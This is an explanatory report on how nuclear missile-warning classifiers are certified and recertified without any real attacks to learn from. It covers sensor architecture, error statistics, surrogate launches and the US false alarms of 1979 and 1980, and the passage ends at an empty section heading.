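# Recertifying nuclear attack-warning classifiers that have never seen an attack

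## What does a missile warning system decide, and what is recertified?

A missile warning system is a network of sensors, computers and people that watches for missile launches and warns a government of any that threaten it. The United States and Canada share one, the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system. Its satellites detect the heat of burning rocket motors, its radars track objects in flight, and its command centres combine the data into a judgement for the US President, the Canadian Prime Minister and their military commanders.

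Software makes part of that judgement. A warning classifier is a program that assigns sensor data to classes such as "no threat" or "attack". Developers may write its rules by hand, or the program may learn them from data. Either way, its purpose is to recognise a nuclear missile attack, and no country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at another. Engineers rewrite the software and connect it to new sensors, and other countries build new missiles. After such a change, someone has to recertify the system, which means deciding again whether it is fit for its stated use.

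### One launch, from satellite to president

If a missile is launched from a silo in Asia, an infrared satellite will usually detect it first, while the motor is still burning. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive for the US Space Force units that run the sensors, assigns the satellites to a squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Some of them are in geosynchronous orbit and constantly watch the same part of the Earth. Other infrared sensors travel on long elliptical orbits that give a better view of the polar regions. Computers at Buckley process the data, and a crew checks the event and sends out a launch report.

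Next, radar stations in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States send out radio waves and measure the echo, so they can follow a missile after its motor has burned out and predict where it will land. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) puts this step minutes after the satellite's first detection.

Both streams go to a correlation centre, where computers and crews work out which reports belong to the same missile. According to a U.S. Air Force budget document, the system at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado integrates and correlates launch data from "certified sources". The network sends a report over a fast communications path and again over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so the centre has to discard the second copy to avoid counting one missile as two.

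NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, is responsible for assessing an attack on North America. In the 1985 account, its command director contacted the sensor sites to find out whether a launch was a valid threat. At the same time, the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference call with NORAD and the bomber and missile forces, and the director told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened the continent. Crews did this routinely for foreign launches. The bomber and missile command of that time no longer exists, but the 2022 directive describes the same sequence. Squadrons pass sensor data to the missile warning centres and to NORAD, and both then pass assessments to national leaders.

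### Detection, discrimination and notification

The most detailed public description of this work is SI 534-16, an instruction from US Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces. Strategic Command issued it on 26 September 2011 and released a censored copy in 2018. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) quotes it at length and warns that a later version may have superseded it. The 2011 edition was still in force in 2017, when 21st Space Wing's *Operations Maintenance Scheduling*, a rulebook for radar units, cited it.

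SI 534-16 divides warning into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a launch or a nuclear explosion from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means deciding whether a detected event threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, based on features such as location and direction of flight. Notification means sending the result to command centres by computer or voice.

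A launch can therefore be real without being a threat. A test missile that lands in its own country's waters should pass the detection stage but not discrimination. An attack has to pass all three stages to be reported.

The instruction relates the ability to perform each role to the rate of anomalous reports, meaning reports of something that did not happen as described. Commanders can adjust this relationship, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Under the instruction, commanders in a theatre of war accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles may arrive within a few minutes. Strategic warning, which informs decisions about nuclear weapons, has to be "unambiguous". Hayes objects that real-world information is normally degraded and that a design which assumes otherwise is misleading. The objection is fair, and the instruction's sentence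 about anomalous reports partly supports it.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The adjustment is easiest to see in a classifier that gives each set of sensor data a score, *s*, and reports an attack when the score reaches a threshold, *t*. Two probabilities then describe its performance:

- The detection probability is P(*s* ≥ *t* | attack), the chance of a report when an attack is under way. The miss probability is one minus this.
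- The false-alarm probability is P(*s* ≥ *t* | no attack), the chance of a report when there is none.

Lowering *t* can raise the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but can't lower either, and raising *t* does the reverse. Changing the threshold to improve one rate therefore risks worsening the other. Avoiding that risk requires better data or a better way of scoring the data.

A false-alarm rate can be given per decision or per year. A classifier that makes one decision a second makes about 31.5 million a year. If it errs once in a million decisions when nothing is happening, it will produce about 32 false alarms a year.

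Real warning software does not have to reduce everything to one score. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a system that generates an alert when data exceed preset thresholds, for example for a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. The four possible outcomes are the same either way.

| | No attack under way | Attack under way |
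|---|---|---|
| **Classifier reports an attack** | False alarm | Detection |
| **Classifier reports no threat** | Correct rejection | Miss |

SI 534-16 defines two errors by theatre warning crews. A "false report" is a report that a crew releases for an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but that the operator did not release.

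The main protection against false alarms in strategic warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. A glint of sunlight can resemble a rocket plume in infrared data, but it returns no radar echo. Space Operations Command states explicitly that satellite warning data cannot by themselves provide unambiguous strategic warning. Two infrared satellites watching the same missile from different angles locate it more accurately than one, but they do not provide dual phenomenology, because whatever resembles a rocket plume in one satellite's data may also resemble one in the other's.

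Requiring two sensors to agree before the system reports an attack reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more attacks. In an invented example, each sensor raises a false alarm once in a thousand decisions and detects 95 percent of attacks. If their errors are independent, the combined system raises a false alarm once in a million decisions but detects only about 90 percent of attacks (0.95 × 0.95), because either sensor can block the report. A fault in the computer that merges the two streams would break that independence and undo most of the gain, as would a missile that is hard for both sensors to detect.

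Sources differ on how strictly the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert follows only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. The 1985 magazine account describes an exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source. The radars may also not cover all of the area from which an attack could come. SI 534-16 rates a sensor system "green", its best grade, when it can cover at least 75 percent of the defined threat area.

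### Certification, and how an approval goes stale

Certification is the formal decision that lets a component take part in this chain. In August 2009 Strategic Command certified the second of the infrared sensors on elliptical orbits, about eight months after the first. Wade explains in *USSTRATCOM accepts America's newest missile warning payload* that operators could then send launch reports from that sensor into the warning networks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, according to the manufacturer, certification meant the sensor had demonstrated "timely, accurate, and unambiguous warning data". Since there had been no attack, the demonstration must have relied on something else, such as real launches of other kinds, which provide evidence about only part of the chain.

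Outsiders cannot see what a component must do to pass. In the released copy of SI 534-16, the ten measures analysts use to judge theatre warning are blacked out. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (2018) is classified in full.

The public documents show that the military controls changes closely. Configuration boards oversee the architecture of the warning system, and the 21st Space Wing rulebook refers to separate instructions from Strategic Command and NORAD on change control and test control. Before a site tests newly installed software or hardware, it normally receives a worksheet listing the test's objectives, procedures, people and equipment. For the top two categories of test, outside testers must circulate their worksheets at least six weeks before the test.

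Accreditation is a separate decision about a simulation. An official accredits a simulation when it is credible enough for a stated purpose, such as standing in for attacks that nobody can stage. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, values simulation because it widens the scope of an evaluation beyond live tests. DOT&E lists the need for an adequate, accredited set of simulations with well-understood limits among the top five challenges for missile defence, which uses some of the same radars. Certifying a classifier on simulated attacks therefore requires accrediting the simulation first, and the certification can be no more reliable than that accreditation.

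Both kinds of approval apply to particular conditions. A classifier's detection probability depends on the program and its threshold, the sensors that supply the data, the background against which an attack would appear, and what the adversary launches. A change in any one of these can make a certificate out of date.

The program changes most visibly. According to the U.S. Space Force, engineers upgrading several early-warning radars modernised 80 percent of the radar and computer subsystems and rewrote all the software. A newer effort called FORGE is changing how the military processes infrared satellite data. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, has announced FORGE's second operational acceptance, the step at which the command that will use a system takes it over. FORGE also has to process data from different sensors, and a $259 million contract that Space Systems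 Command awarded in April 2025 covers both the current satellites and their successors. Combat Forces Command accepted a new long-range radar in Alaska on 4 December 2025, after an operational trial period.

The number of missile launches in the background can change even when the equipment stays the same. Hayes says an uneventful shift at Buckley typically involves six to 20 missiles, compared with hundreds a day during recent wars. Crews may change their procedure at the same time. In peacetime a theatre warning operator must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. A system approved on its record in quiet years will therefore work somewhat differently in an attack.

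A change in the adversary is the hardest to notice. Hayes doubts that a network built around ballistic missiles can give warning of newer delivery systems such as cruise missiles and drones. If another country fields a weapon with a fainter plume or an unfamiliar path, the detection probability may fall suddenly. The false-alarm rate can stay the same, because the sensors still pick up the same sunlight, satellites and test launches as before.

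### Rules, learned programs and the empty column

Soviet and American nuclear command systems used rule-based programs as early as the Cold War, according to SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute. Early-warning systems rely on these programs to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. The programs are predictable, and an engineer can read their rules. But the programs need continuous and extensive updates to adapt to new situations, and someone approves each update.

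There is much less evidence of learned programs. SIPRI finds that people mostly discuss machine learning in early warning as a potential improvement, with a lack of good data among the obstacles, and adds that secrecy severely limits what outsiders can know. Saltini and colleagues call it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into nuclear command systems. They infer this from official statements, including Strategic Command's 2025 description of AI as "central" to modernisation (with the decision to use nuclear weapons left to humans), and from partnerships between AI companies and the US nuclear laboratories. Those partnerships cover research tasks and model evaluation, not the operation of a warning classifier. In July 2026, Hayes still wrote only that AI applications "no doubt" supplement the system. A learned classifier may well be in use somewhere in strategic warning,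 but these accounts do not document one.

The lack of attacks would affect a learned program earlier, because its developers would have no real examples to train it on, but recertification poses much the same problem for both kinds of program. Each day of operation adds entries to the left-hand column of the table, such as glints of sunlight correctly rejected, test launches correctly judged harmless, and occasional false alarms. Engineers can use these entries to estimate the false-alarm rate and check whether a new version has made it worse. The right-hand column has no entries. If a faulty update made the classifier label everything "no threat", it would add only correct entries to the left-hand column, and the operating record would not reveal the fault until the first attack.

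## Which parts of the warning chain meet real events?

The table's attack column is empty only if each entry must be a complete nuclear attack. Reporting an attack takes several smaller decisions, and real launches test some of them every day. A test launch, a rocket carrying a satellite or a missile fired in a regional war is a surrogate event, meaning a real event that resembles part of the critical event (the nuclear attack that the classifier is meant to recognise). Surrogate events provide many positive cases for the early decisions and fewer for the later ones.

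| Step | Real cases | Rare or absent cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Detect a rocket plume** | Thousands of missile launches a year, plus space launches | Hundreds of plumes from missile silos within minutes |
| **Type the missile** | Many short- and medium-range missiles, a few intercontinental tests | Weapons that have never flown in view of the sensors |
| **Predict the impact** | Test flights with known targets, wartime strikes | Intercontinental gliders that manoeuvre |
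| **Count a raid** | Regional salvos of up to about 200 ballistic missiles | Any intercontinental raid |
| **Judge it an attack** | Conventional attacks, including some on US bases | A nuclear attack, or any ballistic missile attack on North America |

### From plume to predicted impact

Detection meets real events far more often than any other part of the warning chain. Large space rockets burn for minutes, as intercontinental missiles do, and Aviation Week's *Space Ops* (2025) reports 263 attempts to reach orbit in 2024, up from 223 the year before. Missile tests are much rarer. Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, the main US range for intercontinental missiles, supported three unarmed Minuteman III launches in 2024, two of them within a day of each other, according to U.S. Space Force's *VSFB achieves historic milestone with 51 launches in 2024*.

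A planned launch is useful because engineers know when and where the motor ignited, so they can tell at once if the system missed it. But the crew usually knows too, so a planned launch tests the sensor and the software better than it tests the people who have to recognise a surprise.

The detection step also has many negative cases. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a Washington research institute's profile of the main US warning satellites, says that they supply data on thousands of non-missile events a year. They can detect explosions, fires and plane crashes. Engineers therefore have both positive and negative cases for this one step.

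Typing means matching a plume and a flight path to a known kind of missile. The US National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps a catalogue of infrared and other signatures for this purpose, according to CSIS. Engineers can measure a signature only if a sensor observes a real flight. China unveiled a new intercontinental missile, the DF-61, in September 2025, according to the US Space Command head's annual statement to the Senate, *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (Whiting, 2026). Until sensors observe such a missile in flight, engineers have to compute what its plume should look like.

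Mistakes in identifying the missile type matter even when the system has detected the launch. SI 534-16, as Hayes quotes it, treats "event mistyping" as an error separate from a false report or a missed launch, because the type of missile determines what commanders do next.

Tests of impact prediction carry over well from one ballistic missile to another, because gravity and air resistance determine most of the path once the motor stops. A regional missile therefore tests much the same calculation as an intercontinental one, and the place where it lands shows whether the prediction was correct. This does not hold for weapons that manoeuvre. In 2021 a Chinese glider travelled 25,000 miles, re-entered the atmosphere and manoeuvred towards a target in China, according to Whiting (2025), in *Fiscal Year 2026 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*. He warned that such weapons make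 the intended target harder to determine.

### Launch counts and missing denominators

Whiting told the Senate that US Space Command's sensors "detected and tracked over 6,000 missile launches" in 2025, which is about 16 a day. This is the broadest official count, covering the whole world and all of the command's sensors, not only satellites. His statement a year earlier gave no total for 2024. His predecessor, James Dickinson, had said earlier that the command had tracked more than 11,000 launches in the war in Ukraine since Russia invaded in February 2022, according to Aviation Week's *Spacecom*.

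More cases came in 2026. Whiting said in April that US systems were detecting Iranian launches and passing the information to forces "in real time" (Combs, 2026, *No one can hear you screen*). He gave no number, and he was describing his own command's performance.

Analysts can't estimate the probability of detection from these figures alone. They would have to divide the launches the system reported by the launches that took place, and the public counts include only the reported ones. The official total for 2025 would be "over 6,000" whether the system missed 60 launches or 600.

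Analysts with access to the data can partly fill this gap by comparing sensors. If radars in one region record 450 launches and satellites record 440 of them, the satellites have detected 97.8 percent of the launches known from radar. This is a fair estimate for all launches only if the missiles that radars miss are no harder for satellites to detect than the others. A small missile that burns briefly and stays low may escape both sensors and so appear in neither record.

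### Missiles fired in war

War provides real attacks, which test ranges cannot. Iran fired more than a dozen missiles at US personnel in Iraq in January 2020, and CSIS reports that the satellites detected them. In June 2025, Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles in mass salvos during its 12-day war with Israel, according to Whiting. It also fired a salvo at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that US forces use. For a theatre warning crew, these attacks met every criterion for a report.

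The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, treats the 12-day war as evidence. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the missile-defence chapter of its 2025 report, lists sustained wartime operation in the region among four significant capabilities that the Missile Defense Agency tested or demonstrated that fiscal year. Transportable radars showed "tracking capacity" during raids by Iranian and Houthi missiles. Infrared satellites contributed to situational awareness, and the command network relayed data between units in "stressing scenarios". At Al Udeid, the Patriot system showed "some capability" against a raid.

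The agency also extensively analysed how the system performed in real-world events. DOT&E calls this work highly valuable for assessing performance, improving software and procedures, and finding features that the test programme lacked. If the war exposed conditions that the planned tests had omitted, a system could have passed the tests without facing those conditions.

These findings are limited as evidence about warning because the public chapter gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the war, and much of it concerns interceptors, which can fail after a perfect warning or succeed after a late one. Evaluators also need the recordings to use wartime cases for recertification, but DOT&E does not have the US Army's data on how Patriot units performed when defending Ukraine against Russian missiles.

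The agency has updated the software of THAAD, a system that intercepts missiles late in their flight, in response to real events. DOT&E wants those updates to undergo their own operational testing. The old version's success in combat is only partial evidence that the new one will work.

### Why single launches do not add up to a mass attack

Iran's attack on Israel on 13 April 2024 presented warning crews with many launches at once, whereas launches had usually come one at a time. The attack included about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. At the warning centres, crews of about half a dozen worked together on each track, and a second operator verified the first one's reading. The crew on duty that day had only just formed, so its members spoke every step aloud.

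Afterwards the Space Force changed both the procedure and the software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*, an officer at the centre that notifies threatened units said that "data is a choke point" and that his unit had removed a couple of bottlenecks so that people and computers could record far more events. The unit also shortened its scripted reports, because a barrage left no time to read them in full. The officer said warning times and data quality were much better when Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October. In the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy*, Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess also described working through "some latency issues" between the attacks.

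These accounts come from people assessing their own work, and they include no error rates. They are better evidence that the bottlenecks existed than that they were fixed, since officers have little reason to invent bottlenecks in their own system. Years of mostly single launches had left those bottlenecks in place. Crews also expected the April attack, because Iran had promised to retaliate for an Israeli air strike. Neither attack shows how quickly a crew would judge a barrage that came without a public threat.

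Suppose that a classifier detects 99 percent of single launches and that each miss is independent of the others. In a raid of 200 missiles, it would detect every missile only about 13 percent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), but it would almost certainly report an attack. Even in a raid of only ten missiles, the chance of missing all of them is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

If a warning system detects 99 percent of single launches and its misses are independent, its chance of missing all ten missiles in a raid is one in 100 billion billion. That figure is meaningless if the misses have a shared cause. Suppose that jamming or a failed processor hides every missile in one raid out of 100. The chance of missing the whole raid is then about one in 100, whether the adversary fires ten missiles or 1,000. For ten missiles, assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of a billion billion.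 Collecting data on more single launches does not help, because engineers could measure the 99 percent rate very precisely and still know nothing about a failure that occurs only during raids.

Shared failures can also corrupt the count without hiding the attack. With independent misses, the classifier in this example would usually report between 196 and 200 missiles. If its computer could follow only 120 tracks at once, it would report at most 120 every time. Two missiles that fly close together may merge into one track. The reverse also happens when a crew reports one missile under two track numbers, which SI 534-16 calls a "double release". The difference between 20 missiles and 200 might matter a great deal to a president deciding how to respond.

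A nuclear adversary would have strong reasons to cause such failures. Whiting calls operating through a first strike his command's "most stressing scenario" and says adversaries have built weapons on the ground and in orbit to threaten missile warning, among other space systems. China's include lasers, jammers and missiles that can destroy satellites. If an attack began with the loss of a satellite, every later detection would depend on a reduced network. The loss might itself be a sign of attack, but the classifier would have to classify data unlike those in its peacetime record.

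Countermeasures are another shared cause, since every missile in a raid can carry the same decoy design. DOT&E says that flight tests, ground tests and detailed simulations have covered too little variety in countermeasures, electronic attack and raid size. It says that US homeland defence has demonstrated a capability against only "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures. Because that judgement covers interception as well as sensing, it does not show that the warning system would miss a larger raid, but the tests offer little evidence either way.

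### Assured warning and strategic warning

Most of the wartime record comes from theatre warning, where commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster. SI 534-16 calls this policy "assured" warning, according to Hayes. Soldiers lose a few minutes when they shelter from a false theatre warning, but a false strategic warning could contribute to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

Strategic and theatre warning share much of their equipment. According to U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*, one unit, Mission Delta 4, provides both with three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar. A launch from Iran therefore exercises satellites, computers and crews that would also handle an intercontinental attack, and evidence that they work under load is relevant to both missions.

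The detection rate itself does not carry over directly. If both missions used the same score but strategic warning had the higher threshold, then

P(*s* ≥ *t*ₛ | attack) ≤ P(*s* ≥ *t*ₜ | attack),

where *t*ₛ is the strategic threshold and *t*ₜ the theatre one. For the same missiles and the same data, the theatre detection rate would be a ceiling on the strategic rate, possibly well above it. The actual release rules are secret, so outsiders cannot say how large the gap is.

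The data also differ. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, each SBIRS infrared payload has a scanning sensor, which scans the Earth continuously for global strategic warning, and a pointing sensor, which revisits chosen areas quickly and has high sensitivity. The scanning sensor also contributes to theatre missions, but a record built on the pointing sensor would provide less evidence about an attack from an area it was not pointed at.

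Intercontinental missiles are generally easier for satellites to detect than the short-range missiles that theatre crews must catch, because their motors are larger and burn for longer. But strategic warning also needs radar to confirm the attack. A missile flying from Iran to Israel does not pass through the coverage of the early-warning radars in Alaska or Greenland, so even a perfect theatre record does not test that confirmation or NORAD's final judgement.

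### Detonation sensors and the Vela event

By contrast, the sensors that watch for nuclear explosions had real explosions to detect for decades. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963, but France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a distinctive double flash. The fireball shines for about a thousandth of a second, dims as the shock wave around it blocks the light, then brightens again for longer. American Vela satellites carried light sensors to recognise this pattern, and they recorded dozens of explosions that other evidence confirmed.

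On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash from somewhere in the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. No country admitted to a test, though many people suspected Israel, perhaps with South African help. A White House panel of scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way that they had not for earlier explosions. The panel thought that a small meteoroid might have struck the satellite and thrown off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

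Other government scientists disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory linked underwater sounds to an explosion in the region, and in 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that those sounds, together with radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, pointed to a nuclear test. But US aircraft searched for fallout and found none. The satellite was also well past its design life, and its detector for an explosion's electromagnetic pulse had failed, so the satellite could not confirm the flash by a second physical effect.

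The dispute has lasted because nobody obtained independent confirmation acceptable to both sides, so engineers cannot record the event as either a detection or a false alarm. The panel could compare the suspect signal with signals from earlier, confirmed explosions, which made the argument more precise. Sensors launched after China's last atmospheric test in October 1980 have never had a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere to record, so each new generation has only the old examples.

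## What can a record without attacks show?

A warning system's operating record contains no nuclear attacks, but engineers can use it to calculate an upper limit on a classifier's false-alarm rate, even if the classifier has never raised a false alarm.

### A limit on the false-alarm rate

Suppose that a classifier has run for *T* years without a false alarm. Its true rate, λ a year, may still be above zero, since a classifier that errs once a decade will more often than not get through five years without an error. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then

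P(no false alarms) = e^(−λ*T*).

The higher the rate, the less likely a quiet record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, engineers set this chance to 5 percent and solve for λ:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

Twenty years without a false alarm give an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. This limit has 95 percent confidence because, if the true rate were higher, fewer than one 20-year period in 20 would pass without a false alarm. The limit falls slowly as the record grows. An agency would need 300 years without a false alarm to claim a rate below one a century on this basis.

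The derivation assumes a constant false-alarm rate, but a warning system's rate probably varies with the season, the sun's activity and the number of launches in view. A limit based on twenty peaceful years may be fair for the next peaceful year but poor for a crisis. The derivation also assumes one false alarm does not make another more likely. A loose connection can produce a burst of alarms in one week and then none for years, so a quiet record gives a better limit on the number of bursts than on the number of alarms.

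The most important assumption for recertification is that the system has not changed. If engineers replaced the software two years ago, only the last two of the 20 years count, and the limit rises from 0.15 to 1.5 a year. They may argue that the change was too small to affect false alarms, but they need evidence about the change itself.

### Two classifiers with the same record

A record without attacks sets no comparable limit on the detection probability, as an invented example shows. A classifier makes one decision a minute and reports an attack when its score reaches 5. When there is no attack, its scores follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A non-attack score reaches 5 about 2.9 times in ten million decisions, or about 0.15 false alarms a year.

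Suppose two such classifiers, A and B, differ only in how they score an attack. Both report an attack when the score is at least 5. A's attack scores follow N(6,1), so it detects 84 percent of attacks. B's follow N(4,1), so it detects 16 percent.

In peacetime, A and B have the same distribution of scores and the same false-alarm rate, and collecting more data will not separate them. If *f*₀ is the distribution of non-attack scores, the probability of any record of *n* scores without an attack is

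*f*₀(*s*₁) × *f*₀(*s*₂) × … × *f*₀(*sₙ*).

The distribution of attack scores does not appear in this expression, so every possible record is equally probable under A and B. Someone who began by thinking A and B equally likely should still think so after a century of faultless operation. Evidence about detection must come from other sources, such as physics, surrogate events or artificial attacks.

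Suppose that engineers then raise the threshold to 5.5 as part of an update.

| | Threshold 5 | Threshold 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms a year (A or B)** | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| **Attacks that A detects** | 84% | 69% |
| **Attacks that B detects** | 16% | 7% |

False alarms fall about 15-fold, to one a century. Every statistic that engineers can compute from the operating record improves, while A's miss probability almost doubles, from 16 to 31 percent. A review board that judged the update by its operating record would approve it. That decision might be right, if false alarms are dangerous enough to justify the extra misses, but the board would be making it without knowing how much the miss probability had risen.

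### How much to believe an alarm

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. If attacks occur at a rate of *r* a year, the classifier detects each with probability *d*, and it raises λ false alarms a year, then

P(attack | alarm) = *rd* / (*rd* + λ).

Analysts who do not know *d* can still use the fact that it is no greater than one. That leaves an upper bound:

P(attack | alarm) ≤ *r* / (*r* + λ).

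If attacks came at a rate of one in 1,000 years and a classifier gave 0.15 false alarms a year, an alarm would have at most a 0.7 percent chance of being real. The chance would be about 0.6 percent for A and about 0.1 percent for B. If a crisis raised the attack rate to one in ten years, the upper bound would be 40 percent for the same alarm from the same classifier. There is no useful lower bound, because nearly all the alarms from a classifier that detects almost no attacks would be false.

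To use the upper bound, analysts need a minimum value for λ, but 20 quiet years establish only that λ is probably no more than 0.15. If λ were one in a million years, the first alarm would almost certainly be real, provided the classifier could detect attacks at all. The first alarm after a completely quiet record is therefore very hard to interpret, and a few past false alarms would make it easier.

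Bayes' rule also applies when a second sensor reports nothing. The lack of a report divides the odds of an attack by about 6.3 if that sensor performs like A, but by only 1.2 if it performs like B. Warning officers rely on this kind of inference. On 21 June 1978, a computer mistake at PARCS, a radar in North Dakota, set off a seven-minute emergency call. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told President Carter's national security adviser that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because PARCS was among the last sensors in the warning sequence. The reasoning was presumably that the earlier sensors should already have reported something. That is sound only if those sensors would have detected a real attack, which their operating record could not establish.

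### The conference counts of 1979 and 1980

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) published an unusually detailed count of American alarms in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They counted emergency conference calls, which had three levels. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts compared data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference brought in the president.

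| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine display conferences** | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| **Display conferences on possible threats to North America** | 78 | 69 |
| **Threat assessment conferences** | 2 | 2 |
| **Missile attack conferences** | 0 | 0 |

Few of these conferences were false alarms in the ordinary sense. According to Hart and Goldwater, the routine ones followed either a real physical event that a sensor had detected or a change in the sensors' position or set-up. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, criticises an earlier mathematical model for treating every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm.

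Of the four threat assessment conferences, only the two that began with sensor data count against the classifier. The other two began with test data or faulty test messages inside NORAD's computers. Depending on what counts as a false alarm, the system raised between two and 147 in 18 months, or between 1.3 and 98 a year. Sources also disagree about the most serious cases. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, puts the alarm below the level of such a conference, which is probably correct.

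The counts also don't fit a constant rate. Display conferences on possible threats were 77 percent more frequent in the first half of 1980 than in 1979. If the underlying rate had been constant, chance would produce a rise that large less than one time in 1,000. Marsh attributes the increase around that time to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. More sensitive sensors may well have improved detection while making the operating record look worse, the opposite of what happened when the threshold was raised in the invented example.

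In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) use counts of false alarms to estimate the risk of nuclear war. They model the alarms as Poisson processes, using US data from 1977 to 1983, and assume that Russia's system works much like the American one. They give their inputs probability distributions to reflect uncertainty. Still, a Poisson model with one average rate for those years would understate how much the rate can shift when someone changes a sensor or a rule.

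The 3/*T* limit applies to the zeros in the bottom row. Hart and Goldwater wrote that no missile attack conference had ever taken place. NORAD began to link its warning systems into one network in 1972, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records. If there were no such conferences in the eight years from then to 1980, the limit is about 0.4 conferences a year. But NORAD brought new computers into service in 1979, so the system as it stood in October 1980 had run for at most 21 months without one, which gives a limit of at least 1.7 a year.

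The record of false alarms was also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of how often a computer or communications fault generated false data, although its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that this might happen two or three times a year. Engineers then added error checks and built a separate test facility. GAO testified to Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD had addressed the problems but the false events had not stopped.

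### The alarms of October 1979 and March 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The radar data put the impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described the call that followed as "a very chilling experience". He thought the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have opened a higher-level call that included the defence secretary. The officer considered it but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

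Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a rocket body in low orbit that was about to re-enter the atmosphere. The earliest account is less certain. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigators had found no malfunction and that further work had made a falling Soviet object look "less probable". The software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles, but the mistake was plausible because PARCS had reported a falling object with high confidence only weeks before. Later analysis may have settled the matter, but Hart and Goldwater do not describe any.

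Knowing what caused a false alarm is important for recertification. If engineers know that a rocket body set it off, they can replay the radar data and require that the next version of the software not raise an alarm. If they don't know the cause, they can still replay the data, but they can't tell whether a version that raises no alarm has fixed the fault or has only become less sensitive to missiles.

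The alarm of 15 March 1980 began with real missiles. Hart and Goldwater say that Soviet submarine crews launched four from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in training. One of them produced an unusual "threat fan", the range of places where a missile might land based on its path so far. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, mentions only two missiles and says that the fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers closed the threat assessment conference five minutes later, after establishing that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought they had been prudent to call it.

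On that occasion the sensors correctly detected the launch, but the early prediction of where the missiles would land was too broad. The record should count the event as both a success for detection and a false alarm for discrimination. Recording it only as a false alarm would lose the evidence that the system had detected real submarine missiles.

GAO names the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, as the source of the October alarm, but on the next page says it also "caused the March 15 false alert". The October attribution is well supported. Odom named the radar within two days, and the senators and the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also identify it as the source. None of these accounts links it to March, and missiles flying from the Kurils to Kamchatka would have been on the far side of the Pacific from Oregon.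 The auditors most likely wrote the wrong date.

The slip could lead an engineer to conclude that the cause of the March alarm had been removed, because a newer radar in California had replaced Mount Hebo by 1981. Retiring the old Oregon radar would not solve the problem of a broad threat fan early in a missile's flight. GAO warned that false launch reports could recur, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

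### Input changes and score margins

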